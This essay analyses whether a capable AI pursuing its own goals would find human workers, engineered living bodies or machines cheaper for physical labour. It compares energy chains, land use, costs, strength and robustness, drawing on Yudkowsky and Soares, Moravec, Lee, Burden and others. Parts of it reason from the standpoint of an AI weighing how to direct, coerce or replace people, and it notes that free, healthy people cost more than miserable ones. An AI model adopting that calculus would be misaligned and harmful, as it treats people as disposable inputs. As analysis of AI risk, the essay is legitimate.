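# Human bodies or machines: which would make better robots for a capable AI?

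## The claim and what it compares

AI runs on physical equipment, most of which people look after. They mine copper, string cables, replace failed cooling pumps and deliver new chips. An AI powerful enough to pursue its own goals would still need this work done. It could keep using people, since there are about eight billion of them, they have hands, and they already know the jobs. Some find this reassuring because an AI that depends on human labor has a reason to keep people alive.

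People commonly reply that the human body is poor equipment. It spends much of its energy on things other than the job, its faults are hard to diagnose and repair, and nobody can refit it for a new task as a mechanic refits a machine. Engineers, or the AI itself, would therefore design something better. People often treat this reply as a single claim, but it combines questions about energy, strength, upkeep and price that could each have a different answer. The answers may also depend on the kind of living body.

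A worker's *substrate* is the physical material it is made of, which is living tissue in a human and engineered parts such as steel, magnets and silicon in a machine. An *actuator* is anything that turns energy into controlled movement, such as a muscle or an electric motor. To an AI that needs a crate moved, a whole dock worker is also an actuator.

### Statements of the claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the claim in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* they write that people are useful for many things but are not the best solution for most of them. They give examples from chess and medicine. In chess, a human paired with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. In medicine, doctors who consult an AI often diagnose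 less well than the AI does by itself. Both examples are about thinking, so they give some reason to expect that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) would have no use for human advice, but almost no reason to expect that it would have no use for human bodies.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think people resist the claim because they start from an outcome they like and then invent a reason why an AI would like it too. Some people may well arrive at their view this way, but that isn't evidence about the cost of motors.

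*Designing for perpetual control*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, contains a longer argument. One participant had suggested that humans might protect themselves by merging with machines. Another replied that this would be unstable, because the organic parts underperform and competition would eliminate them. They supported this with a long section of an essay they were editing. The essay divides work into physical, intellectual and reproductive labour, and discusses whether humans could still offer any of each kind to an economy of machines.

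The essayist argues that the value of human physical labour to machines is "effectively nil", and has been heading there since cars displaced horses. Vehicles already do most of the moving, the essayist says, and some robots put thousands of horsepower through their limbs, a strain no human limb could take. Robots can also work for days in heat and pressure that would soon kill an animal. The essayist's example of a hostile workplace is a smeltery, which favours the conclusion because nobody proposes to pour steel by hand. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk* between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, raises harder cases. Lee's list of jobs that still require people includes climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it, where a robot's extra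 power would not help.

The essayist calls human bodies "messy" in the part on intellectual labour. A body contains membranes full of reacting molecules, whereas the molecules in a piece of hardware stay where they are. Manufacturers can therefore standardise hardware in a way that nobody can standardise tissue, and two chips from different factories behave alike. The essayist concludes from this that standard parts process information faster and more consistently. Applying the argument to repair takes a further step: if every elbow joint matches every other, a technician can compare the bad one with a good one and swap it. This holds only as far as the joints do match, and wear makes them differ.

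The claim goes back at least half a century. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, argued that machines only as clever as people would still have "enormous advantages" over them. They would cost far less to produce and maintain, specialise easily, and work tirelessly in places such as the deep ocean and outer space, where keeping a human alive is very expensive. He assumed that their sensors and limbs would match human ones, because 1970s technology already did better in many areas. That assumption has not held up for at least the hand, which Lee says today's robots still cannot equal, with its many touch sensors and degrees of freedom.

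Moravec's essay discusses both parts of the modern complaint, inefficiency and difficulty of debugging, but does not connect them. In a section on a proposed computer with many processors, he describes diagnostic programs that track down a broken data wire, and a spare network that could run the system while someone debugged the main one. He does not compare any of this with the human body. He comes closer when he imagines a human mind copied into a computer with a port that lets the mind's owner read out the program, examine it and change it, "in ways currently completely out of the question". There he is contrasting the computer with a brain, and he makes no similar comparison for backs or knees.

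In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares bring the two halves closer together. They write that organisms are nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength, and that evolved designs have a "patchy, hacky, hugely tangled look" to a human engineer. They explain that natural selection cannot start again from scratch. Each small change has to be an improvement by itself, so selection can hardly ever reach an improvement that needs several changes at once. Their example is the nerve that controls the giraffe's larynx, which runs from the brain down the neck, loops around the main artery of the heart and climbs back up, about fifteen feet in total. In fish the same nerve ran straight to the gills, and its route stayed the same as necks grew longer. This shows that bodies are hard to redesign, which is different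 from being hard to debug, though the two probably go together.

### The case for living bodies

However, Lee points out that a cut finger heals itself, and that nobody knows how to get the same result from traditional manufacturing. He compares the human body to a bird: aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but no engineer is close to building something that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Countercurrents' *How Much for One Protein?* (2025) adds that our gadgets cannot copy themselves, feed themselves or fend off pathogens. Living things also grow from common materials. A tree makes wood largely from carbon in the air, while an electric motor needs mined copper. And many human bodies already work in places where robots would be expensive to install. The LessWrong post *Thinking inside the rainforest* argues on this basis that an AI that cared about efficiency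 would use fewer resources, in some regions, by leaving the work to the biological agents already doing it.

### Three candidates and two horizons

Most of that case also applies to other organisms. Cows heal, and algae grow from common elements. Only the last consideration, that the workers already exist and are already skilled, applies mainly to humans. So there are three options to compare: human bodies, other organisms, and machines.

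Humans as they are make up one of them, with the bodies that evolution left them and whatever training they have had.

Another is the *biorobot*, a living body designed or grown to do work. Biorobots hardly exist yet. The closest examples are Xenobots, tiny clusters of living frog cells, which the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as synthetic proto-organisms. They have ordinary frog genes, and the laboratory uses them to study how flexibly cells can organise themselves rather than to carry things. Moravec considered a much more ambitious version, in which engineers would design successive generations of humans by mathematics and simulation, as they design aircraft. He dismissed it as building robots "out of proteins instead of metal and plastic".

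The remaining option is machines, including excavators and conveyor belts as well as the *humanoid robot*, which has a roughly human shape and can use tools and spaces made for people. According to Lee, the humanoid is seldom the best choice even among machines, because for most tasks a simpler robot is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair, and can do nine tenths of the job if a person sets the box of parts beside it.

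With biorobots on the list, "humans are poor robots" no longer implies "biology is a poor substrate", and much of the evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second. The giraffe's problem is the route its nerve takes, and a more direct nerve would still be living tissue. Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is even clearer. In the vertebrate eye, the nerves lie in front of the light-detecting cells and have to leave through a hole at the back, which produces a blind spot. The octopus eye is also biological, but it has no blind spot because its nerves lie behind those cells.

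Algae may be the best argument for using biological material. The same two authors describe them as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Algae contain ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, and a ribosome can make almost any protein it receives instructions for. Someone could therefore accept every criticism of the human body's design and still conclude that a capable AI should grow its workers. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that AI will first do without human workers by using some energy-efficient, biologically inspired technology, skipping the long process of scaling up robots.

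Showing that the substrate itself is poor requires evidence of what living tissue cannot do under any design, and some exists. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the forces holding a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron, and possibly hundreds of times weaker. Moravec adds that protein is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure. These objections apply to biorobots as much as to people, but how serious they are is less clear. Living things also produce bone and wood, which rely on stronger bonds, and Yudkowsky and Soares think such materials are rare because they are hard to evolve, a problem a designer would not have. Moravec narrowed his objection in a companion essay, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), where he calls protein less than ideal "away from Earth". That rules it out for work on the surface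 of the Moon, but not in a warehouse on Earth.

The answer also depends on when the comparison is made. With today's technology, the candidates are living people and the machines that factories can build now or with modest improvements, and the evidence consists of measurements and repair costs. Lee describes a humanoid prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. He compares this with a human body, which can work for ten, twenty or thirty years with the right inputs.

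Under mature technology, the candidates are anything a very capable designer could build after long development, within the laws of physics. The evidence is mostly calculations. In 1998, Robert Freitas worked out a theoretical design for an artificial red blood cell, a microscopic pressure tank made of diamond or sapphire-like crystal. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to tissue as a natural cell of the same volume. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who cite the design with approval, think it plausible that this exact version would not work. The design is decent evidence that blood is far from the physical limit, but it doesn't help an AI decide whether to use people or machines next year.

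Some sources seem to disagree only because they consider different time horizons. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence could design minds that use far less energy than human ones. The LessWrong essayist concedes that human brains process information more efficiently than hardware does, but is talking about present-day chips. Lee doubts that AI will be able to do without human labour in the coming decades, but still thinks that enough smart AI would probably figure something out.

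### The measure

To compare a muscle with a motor, or a docker with a forklift, one needs a common unit. The measure used here is the cost to the AI of one unit of useful physical work:

cost per unit = (making + powering + repairing + directing the worker) ÷ units of useful work over the worker's life

A unit of useful work is a completed task, such as putting a crate on the right shelf or splicing a cable. Joules are unsuitable as the unit because a crane delivers far more of them than an electrician does but cannot wire a socket. Cost means money while the AI buys what it needs in a human economy. Outside such an economy, it means the energy, materials and time that the AI could have used for something else.

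Making, powering and directing a worker each involve more than they may seem to. The cost of making a robot includes a share of the factory. Making a human worker includes raising a child, which is slow and expensive, but the AI would spend nothing to make the adults already alive. Powering a person takes food, shelter and sleep. Directing a machine means programming and supervising it, while directing people means paying, persuading or coercing them. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI tells people what to do through earpieces, but hopes they would refuse to put up with it. Such refusal would add to the expense of directing them. The expense of using people also depends on how well the AI treats them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that "happy, healthy, free people" are the efficient choice, and such people presumably cost more to keep than miserable ones.

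How long a body or machine lasts can affect its hourly cost more than everything else. Suppose a robot costs a million dollars, as in Lee's sketch, and wears out after 1,000 hours of work. Its purchase price alone comes to $1,000 an hour. If it lasted 50,000 hours, about what a person works in twenty-five years of full-time employment, that figure would fall to $20, even if its strength and electricity use stayed the same. Wasted energy, the most familiar objection to the human body, matters only in proportion to energy's share of the total cost.

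## Energy: from sunlight to useful work

Following the energy from the sun to the crate can show how large energy's share is. Each step loses some energy, and multiplying the efficiencies of the steps gives the efficiency of the whole chain. Suppose a labourer and a robot each work for eight hours at 75 watts of mechanical power, which comes to 0.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The assumed 75 watts is about the power needed to lift a 15-kilogram box half a metre every second, and few people could keep up much more than that for a whole shift.

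### The labourer's chain

Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, averaged crop yields from more than 180 countries. A square metre of maize gives about 2,640 kilocalories of edible food a year, and a square metre of wheat 1,390. They assume that each square metre receives 700 to 2,700 kWh of sunlight a year, depending on location. At the midpoint, 1,700 kWh, maize turns 0.18% of the sunlight into food and wheat about 0.1%. These percentages are low partly because much of the year's light falls when no crop is growing and because people cannot eat most of the plant.

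The body then burns the food to make ATP, the molecule that powers muscles, with an efficiency of about 70%. Muscle fibre turns about 30% of the energy in ATP into movement, so the two steps together have an efficiency of about 21%, and 0.6 kWh of work takes 2.9 kWh of food. The 70% and 30% figures come from *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024), a review that compares animals and robots part by part and concludes that animals run better because their parts work together better. The 70% is for fat, but the calculation here applies it to all food.

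A labourer's body can't be switched off between shifts. It uses about 100 watts even at rest, or 2.4 kWh over 24 hours. That figure is slightly high: *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024) uses a formula for mammals that gives about 88 watts for a 100-kilogram person. Together with the energy for work, the labourer needs 5.3 kWh a day, or some 4,500 kilocalories. This is a lot of food, but it is only 2.2 times the resting rate, and Burden cites a range of 1.3 to 7 times for what animals can sustain without losing weight. About 11% of the food energy becomes work. The labourer also has to eat on days off, when none of it does.

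### The robot's chain

Manufacturers usually quote an efficiency of about 20% for solar cells, measured under standard test conditions. Leger and colleagues found that the median of 628 large solar farms turned 4.9% of the sunlight falling on its land into electricity. The figure for farms is lower because there are gaps between the rows, dust settles on the panels, heat lowers their voltage, and the inverters lose some power.

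Electric motors can turn more than 90% of their electricity into movement, according to Burden and colleagues. Charging and discharging the battery also loses energy, assumed here to be 10%. Like a body, a robot uses energy even at rest. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a 31-kilogram humanoid that can also roll on wheels. Standing still, it drew 74 watts. Less than half a watt of this was mechanical power, and the rest went to the onboard computer, motor electronics and similar components. Per kilogram, the idle robot uses more energy than a resting person, but its owner can turn it off after eight hours.

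| | Labourer | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight to food or electricity | 0.18% (maize) | 4.9% |
| Energy spent on 0.6 kWh of work | 2.9 kWh | 0.67 kWh |
| Energy spent on idling | 2.4 kWh (24 hours) | 0.59 kWh (8 hours) |
| Battery losses | none | 0.14 kWh |
| Total for the day | 5.3 kWh | 1.4 kWh |
| Food or electricity to work | 11% | 43% |
| Sunlight to work | 0.02% | 2.1% |
| Land needed for a year of such days | 625 m² | 6 m² |

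The 43% is plausible for a real robot, since X2-N turned between 28% and 54% of its battery power into mechanical power while walking.

A robot needs about a hundredth of the land that a person needs to do the same work. The machine itself accounts for only a factor of four, and the remaining factor of 27 is the difference between a solar farm and a maize field. Most of the human disadvantage therefore comes from how poorly crops capture sunlight, although the body usually gets the blame.

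The result also holds for a robot that uses much more energy. X2-N is small and might not manage a labourer's lifting. Boston Dynamics (2025) says its 90-kilogram humanoid, Atlas, runs for four hours on a battery, or two with heavy lifting. If batteries make up 9% of its weight, the average for four-legged robots in Burden's sample, an eight-hour shift would take between 3 and 7 kWh. On that guess, Atlas might use more energy than the labourer but would still need no more than about 35 square metres of solar farm.

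Biorobots that ate crops would share the labourer's problem, but they might not need crops. Leger and colleagues focus on bacteria that grow on hydrogen, methanol or formate made with solar electricity. They calculate that up to 0.4% of the sunlight could end up as protein for people, about twice what maize achieves, although nobody could live on protein alone. Using the whole microbe would raise this to 0.8%. People can't eat much of it, because their bodies break down its nucleic acids into uric acid, which can cause gout. Farm animals have an enzyme that prevents this, and someone designing a living worker would presumably include it. Even then, the solar farm would keep a sixfold advantage at this step.

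The labourer's chain omits the energy used for tractors, fertiliser and cooking, and the robot's omits the energy used to make the panels. Engineers express the energy used to make a power source as an energy payback time, which is how long the source must run to yield that much energy.

### Storage and range

Bodies carry much more usable energy per kilogram than machines do. Burden calculates that a kilogram of body fat delivers 6.7 kWh, a kilogram of petrol and its tank 2.7 kWh, and a kilogram of battery about 0.2 kWh. Petrol itself contains more energy than fat (13 kWh per kilogram against 11), but a small petrol engine wastes three quarters of it and the tank adds weight, whereas fat tissue is 87% fuel and cells capture most of its energy. The review's main text gives fat a 50-fold advantage over batteries, but the figures in its supplement support only about 30-fold.

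These figures overstate fat's advantage because they measure its energy as ATP, before the muscles lose 70% of it, but measure petrol's energy as it leaves the engine. When the energy from fat and batteries is also measured as movement, fat delivers 2.0 kWh per kilogram and batteries just under 0.2. Fat then no longer beats petrol, and its lead over batteries shrinks to about tenfold.

A tenfold lead is still large, and it arises because fat and petrol burn with oxygen from the air, while an ordinary battery has to carry all the chemicals it needs. By Burden's formula, a 100-kilogram person has about 18 kilograms of fat, enough in theory to meet the labourer's daily energy needs for a month, though nobody could safely burn all of it. Biology's better storage gives it more range, but its less efficient conversion raises the electricity bill. Burden and colleagues know of no fundamental barrier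 to an engineered power supply that would beat metabolism at both storing and delivering energy.

Batteries already deliver more power per kilogram (10.9 kilowatts) than metabolism (1.2) or a petrol engine (0.2). Recharging is slow, but a robot near a charger can avoid the wait by swapping batteries. Atlas changes its own in three minutes, while the spent one takes an hour and a half to charge. So the body's longer range matters little in a warehouse, but a great deal when the work is far from a charger, such as on a remote line of telephone poles.

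The best-known attempt to give a walking robot more range is Cornell University's Ranger. *Design and control of Ranger* (Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina, 2012) reports that in May 2011 it walked 65 kilometres on one charge, taking 186,076 steps at 2.1 kilometres an hour. It used 493 watt-hours, about the energy in a sandwich. Engineers compare the efficiency of such walks by *cost of transport*, the energy used per unit of weight and distance. Ranger's was 0.28 on the record walk and 0.19 in a later trial with a better controller. Burden and colleagues say it was half the human figure, which fits the later trial better than the record walk.

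To achieve this, Ranger's designers gave up nearly everything else. It weighs 9.9 kilograms and has no knees or arms. Its four legs move in two pairs, so it hardly has to balance from side to side. A person started it by hand and steered it by radio. It walked on a smooth, level track. Burden and colleagues point out that a small rock could have made it fall. Nearly a quarter of its weight was battery, more than twice the usual share.

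More capable humanoids also use more energy. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a cost of transport of 0.41 to 0.62 for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, counting only the power at its joints, not the computer or electrical losses. Training could lower this figure without any change to the robot. In simulation, the researchers tilted gravity by up to five degrees, as if the robot were walking downhill, and removed the tilt before training ended. Combined with recordings of human movement, this lowered the real robot's cost of transport when walking forward by 16%. Without the recordings, the reduction was only 4.5%, which is within the variation between trials.

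Ning and colleagues measured X2-N's cost of transport at the battery. At a commanded speed of one metre per second, it was 1.65 on foot and 0.32 on wheels. Part of that gap is due to slow walking. The energy and power figures imply that the robot covered only about a third of a metre each second on foot, so it drew idle power for longer over the same distance. But it also used less power on wheels, 111 watts against 173. On a flat floor, then, much of a humanoid's energy use comes from having legs.

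### The energy of control

Directing a worker's movements also takes energy. Ranger's electronics used about 5 watts in the later trial, based on its builders' figures, but they only had to maintain a steady stride. A robot that has to find the right cable and decide what to do with it needs far more computing. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid robots, performs up to 2,070 trillion low-precision calculations a second within 130 watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, by the usual textbook estimate. Running a Thor at full power for eight hours would bring the robot's energy use for the day to about 2.6 kWh, half the energy in the labourer's food.

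Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI minds to be cheaper to run than human ones, though they give no figures on the If Anyone Builds It site. The LessWrong essayist gives brains the advantage. Which of them is right depends on whether one counts the power used by the brain alone, the power used by the whole body, or the sunlight needed to supply it. The brain alone uses 20 watts and the Thor 130, so by that measure the essayist is right, provided the brain does at least as much with its power. It still does more when guiding a pair of hands. But a brain needs a body, and a resting body uses 100 watts, close to the Thor's 130. The Thor also needs much less sunlight. Supplying a resting person takes about 55 kilowatts of sunlight on a maize field, while supplying the Thor takes less than 3 kilowatts on a solar farm.

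A robot might also rely on larger computers in a data centre. By the same arithmetic, each robot's computing could use about 2,700 watts of solar electricity, enough for about twenty Thors, before it needed as much sunlight as growing maize to feed a resting person. Whether a large model would stay within this limit depends on how often each robot had to use it.

Human workers can require remote computing too. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the organisation Forethought, describes AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work on detailed instructions from an AI. The workers might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could advise them in real time. This arrangement would use energy for the AI's computing as well as for the worker's brain.

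Yudkowsky and Soares's claim therefore holds today if a robot needs no more than twenty Thors and the people it replaces eat crops. Their case is stronger with mature technology, because the brain controls a human body on 20 watts and no known law of physics prevents an engineered controller from doing as well.

### How many bodies sunlight could run

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how many humanoid robots the Earth could support. They put the sunlight reaching the planet at 2 × 10^17 watts, assume that 5% of it goes to robots, and assume that each robot uses 100 watts, like a human body:

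(0.05 × 2 × 10^17 watts) ÷ 100 watts = 10^14 bodies

That is a hundred trillion. The calculation ignores conversion losses by treating the 5% as energy that has already reached the body as food or electricity. If 5% is instead the share of sunlight falling on the fields or solar farms, maize would turn those 10^16 watts into 1.8 × 10^13 watts of food, enough for 180 billion people at rest or about 80 billion labourers. Wheat would support roughly half as many. Protein from bacteria, at 0.4% efficiency, would supply the energy for 400 billion people at rest. Solar farms could run about 5 trillion robots at 100 watts each.

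Adding food to the chain therefore cuts the estimate more than 500-fold for people, while adding solar farms cuts it about 20-fold for robots. Even the smaller numbers are probably twice too high, because 2 × 10^17 watts is roughly the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. The ground receives only about half of that, at 1,700 kWh per square metre a year. Today's solar farms could not deliver 10^16 watts even if they covered the whole planet, oceans included, so the original figure is a guess about far better collectors. These errors matter less for Davidson and Hadshar's purpose, which is to see how many times the robot population could double before energy ran short. A 20-fold error changes that by four or five doublings out of about thirty.

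### When energy decides the matter

At present, energy hardly affects the choice between a person and a robot. Davidson and Hadshar put a US manual labourer's pay at about $40,000 a year, or $160 for each of 250 working days. Leger and colleagues estimate that protein made with solar electricity would cost $4 to $5 a kilogram, several times the price of protein from soybean meal. Even at that price, the labourer's 4,500 kilocalories a day would cost about $5, or 3% of the daily wage.

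The robot's energy matters even less. Davidson and Hadshar assume a price of about $100,000 for a humanoid. If it worked every day for ten years, which is generous, the purchase price would come to $27 a day. The 1.4 kWh of electricity it uses each day would cost 28 cents at 20 cents per kWh. Making the robot last 10% longer would save far more than free electricity would.

Energy would matter sooner in places where nothing grows. If the only food came from bacteria grown with solar electricity, about 8% of the electrical energy would end up in the food. The labourer would then need about 64 kWh of electricity a day, compared with 1.4 kWh for the robot.

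Once robots could build robots cheaply and had begun to run out of room, wages and purchase prices would no longer hide how much more work a field can provide by powering robots than by feeding people. An AI that wanted as much physical work as possible from the planet would then have to decide how to use each field. The 625 square metres of maize that feed one labourer could instead hold solar panels to power about a hundred robots doing the same work, or about eighteen if each used as much power as the highest guess for Atlas.

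## Strength, speed and dexterity

The energy comparison assumed that the robot could do the labourer's job. To do that job, a real robot would need to be strong enough, move well enough and use its hands skilfully enough.

Burden and colleagues set out to explain why animals run better than robots. They divided every runner into five subsystems (power, frame, actuators, sensors and control) and compared the living and engineered versions of each. Most of their measures adjust for size, so a cockroach can be compared with a horse. They took the values from published studies and left out anything that no working runner uses, such as spider silk, even though it is very strong.

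They found no principled way to average such different animals and machines, so they picked representative ones, which gave them some freedom to favour one side. However, their supplement lists the figures they chose, and a few of these change the impression the main text gives.

### Part by part

Burden gives these figures, among others, in the supplement:

| Measure | Living | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
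| Strength for density (kN·m/kg) | bone 85 | carbon fibre 516, steel 172, aluminium 112 |
| Stiffness for density (MN·m/kg) | bone 10 | carbon fibre 71, aluminium 28, steel 25 |
| Peak torque (N·m/kg) | muscle 6 to 133 | motors, with or without gears, 14 to 164 |
| Power (W/kg) | muscle 50 to 350 | bare motors 1,000 to 10,000, geared joints 94 to 426 |
| Smallest detectable strain | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |

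A material's strength for its density determines how long a rod of it can hang from one end before breaking under its own weight. The limit is about 9 kilometres for bone, 18 for steel and 53 for carbon fibre, which makes carbon fibre about six times as strong as bone for its weight. Steel is twice as strong as bone by the supplement's figures, although the review's main text ranks it last for strength because it is so heavy. A robot therefore doesn't need exotic materials to have stronger limbs than a person.

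These measures omit some of bone's merits, such as a spongy interior that stops cracks from spreading. Living materials also compare better as springs. Tendon can store more energy per kilogram than carbon fibre, though Kevlar stores over twice as much as tendon, and natural rubber stores about 25 times as much as Kevlar. Natural rubber is the best spring on the list. The supplement counts it as an engineering material, but it is a biological product that comes from a tree, and no animal's body uses it.

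Comparing bare motors with muscle overstates the motors' advantage in a robot limb. A bare motor produces 1,000 to 10,000 watts per kilogram, far more than muscle, but only when it spins fast. Limbs move slowly and need a lot of torque, or turning force, so the motor needs gears, which add weight and waste power. The three complete robot joints in the supplement produce 94, 329 and 426 watts per kilogram. The muscles that straighten a human knee produce 117, and the highest figure for muscle, 350, comes from a quail's wing. The robot joints therefore range from about 20% less power per kilogram than the human knee muscles to about 3.6 times as much. This comparison may still favor the motors, because many of their figures are short-term maxima that would overheat them if sustained, while the knee figure comes from tests lasting five to ten minutes.

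Both kinds of actuator are powerful enough for ordinary labour. Lifting boxes at a steady 75 watts takes less than a kilogram of human knee muscle or of any of those three joints. For heavier loads, a forklift can replace the humanoid.

Muscle compares better with motors on torque. The muscles that bend a human elbow produce 133 newton-metres per kilogram, against 14 for one motor without gears, but a geared robotic ankle reaches 164. Muscles also come in almost any shape and size, so a body can fit one wherever it needs another movement, and a muscle with some damaged fibres still pulls. Some engineers try to get these benefits by attaching living muscle to a machine.

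Eyes and the best electronic detectors are about equally good at sensing light. Both can register a single photon, and a human eye has about as many light receptors as an expensive phone camera has pixels. Engineered strain gauges can detect deformations at least a thousand times smaller than living sensors can, partly because the gauges are longer. But animals have far more sensors. A robot typically has one angle sensor per joint, fewer than a hundred in all. A person has 200,000 touch receptors according to the review's main text, or 20,000 according to its supplement. The larger number is more plausible, because Fortune (2025) puts the number of receptors for light touch in the hand alone at 17,000.

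The comparison of control systems is also mixed. Signals take at least a thousand times longer to travel along a nerve than along a network cable. Brains have far more neurons than the chips designed to imitate them, but it isn't clear how many of those neurons are needed for running. One parasitic wasp flies, feeds and finds hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

### The whole runner

Even with parts this good, robots still trailed animals in range, agility and robustness in 2024, according to Burden and colleagues. Robustness here means how well a runner copes with changes to its body or surroundings. A horse copes with a twentyfold increase in weight between birth and adulthood, and many lizards and insects can shed a limb to distract a predator and escape on the rest. Robots run much worse when they lose a leg or take on a heavy load.

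The researchers didn't score individual robots. Burden explains in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, an informal account of the project, that existing measures of agility and robustness don't capture what people mean by those words, and that the team didn't want to embarrass colleagues whose robots would have scored badly. The conclusion that animals are ahead overall is therefore a judgement, although few roboticists would have disputed it at the time.

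To see whether better parts would let robots match animals, Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg with the best part of each kind. It burned fat, moved carbon-fibre limbs with muscle and sent signals through network cables. Then they imagined a simulated robot with unbreakable limbs, ideal motors, perfect information and almost unlimited computing. They suspect that even this robot would be less agile and robust than a real animal, because nobody would know how to design and control it. They conclude that animals outperform robots mainly because an animal's parts work together better.

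Burden and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination and didn't run the simulation, so it relies on their intuition about what the simulation would show. They give several reasons why good parts are hard to combine. One is that engineers lack good measures of running performance, so they don't know exactly what to improve. Another is that parts constrain one another. Gears give a motor more torque, for example, but they also make the joint less able to yield when the foot hits the ground, so designers have to add a spring. Parts also behave in unexpected ways once they are connected (the review calls this emergence), and engineers may only discover this by connecting them. Finally, there are far too many combinations to try them all. Burden and colleagues suggest developing small groups of parts together, such as the motor, gears, spring and sensor of one joint, before attempting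 a whole robot.

Robots have become much faster since then. The winner of the 400 metres at the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in 2025, took 88 seconds (Popa, *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, 2026). The 2026 winner took 38.15 seconds, against a human record of 43.03 (Global Times, *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal*, 2026). Over the same year, the best robot time for 100 metres fell from more than 12 seconds to 8.64 (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s*, 2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58. Robots also beat the human records for the 1,500 metres and the high jump at the 2026 Games, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*

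Robots improved as much over long distances. Only six of the 21 humanoids that entered a Beijing half-marathon in 2025 finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). In April 2026 a humanoid won the race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while navigating by itself, almost seven minutes faster than the human record (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). A four-legged robot has completed a full marathon on one battery charge in just under four hours and twenty minutes (Krywko, *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*).

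On a flat track, animals in general may still outrun robots, but humans no longer do. The fastest humanoid averaged about 42 kilometres an hour over 100 metres, while a greyhound can exceed 60. The records also fit the first obstacle that Burden and colleagues describe, which is that engineers who know how a machine will be evaluated can use prototyping, optimisation and learning to improve its score. A race has a very clear score, and the phone maker Honor lengthened its robot's legs by ten centimetres before the 2026 Games, according to Popa. Long legs probably don't fully explain the speed, since Unitree claims a top speed of 12.66 metres a second for a prototype with legs only 85 centimetres long, according to TechSpot's *Unitree shows off its new Superman robot* (2026).

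Robustness is harder to score than speed, and the sprinting robots did badly at it. After the 100-metre final, the champion and several other robots crashed into a padded barrier. Sparks flew from some of them, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), the UCLA engineer Dennis Hong called an earlier run at the Games a significant milestone, but thought a harder test was whether robots can stop safely, notice obstacles, recover from mistakes and carry on working. Those abilities matter more than speed to an AI that needs crates moved, because few jobs require running 100 metres in under nine seconds, and robots that were damaged on every trip would be expensive.

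### Chemical bonds and the strength of flesh

Bone is weaker than carbon fibre, and Yudkowsky thinks living tissue has to be weak because the forces that hold its folded proteins in shape are weak. He has often identified these as van der Waals forces, slight attractions between neighbouring atoms that he likens to static cling, and contrasted them with the covalent bonds in diamond, in which atoms share electrons. He thinks a designer who used covalent bonds throughout could build something like a bacterium, but far tougher.

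A physicist who checked the claim replied that proteins are full of covalent bonds. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids joined by covalent bonds. The chain then folds, and hydrogen bonds and other weak forces hold the folds in place, sometimes helped by extra covalent bonds between sulphur atoms. In a drawing of one common kind of fold, the physicist counted roughly nine covalent bonds for every hydrogen bond. Covalent bonds take hundreds of kilojoules per mole to break, hydrogen bonds about 10, and van der Waals attractions 4 or less.

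Yudkowsky answered that counting bonds misses the point, because a structure fails at its weakest joint. A frame of steel beams fastened with sticky tape is only as strong as the tape. This reply works well for soft tissue but less well for tissues that carry loads. In collagen, the main protein of tendon, covalent chains run the length of the fibre, with covalent links between them. Weak bonds can also add up. Pulling on one long strand in a collagen fibre will snap it before it slides out, because so many weak bonds along its length resist the pull.

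Yudkowsky conceded some of this. He withdrew a remark that biology sticks to ionic bonds and static cling, because lignin, which stiffens wood, has covalent bonds. He also accepted that the bonds in bone mineral are individually about as strong as those in diamond, and that bone is weaker mainly because its structure is irregular and full of fault lines. When others pointed out that diamond is brittle, he said he hadn't expected that. On the usual scale of toughness (resistance to cracking), ordinary diamond scores about 2, while bone scores 2 to 4 and higher once a crack starts to grow. Some unusual forms of diamond score above 20, so carbon itself isn't the reason ordinary diamond is brittle.

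A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim still holds. Heat can unfold a protein at temperatures far too low to break its chain, so a machine with only covalent bonds could work in places that would kill any cell, and it could have harder parts. But bonds that are a hundred times stronger don't make a material a hundred times stronger. Carbon fibre, which gets its strength from covalent bonds, is six times as strong as bone. Another physicist in the discussion guessed that even an ideal carbon composite would be less than ten times as strong as the best biological materials.

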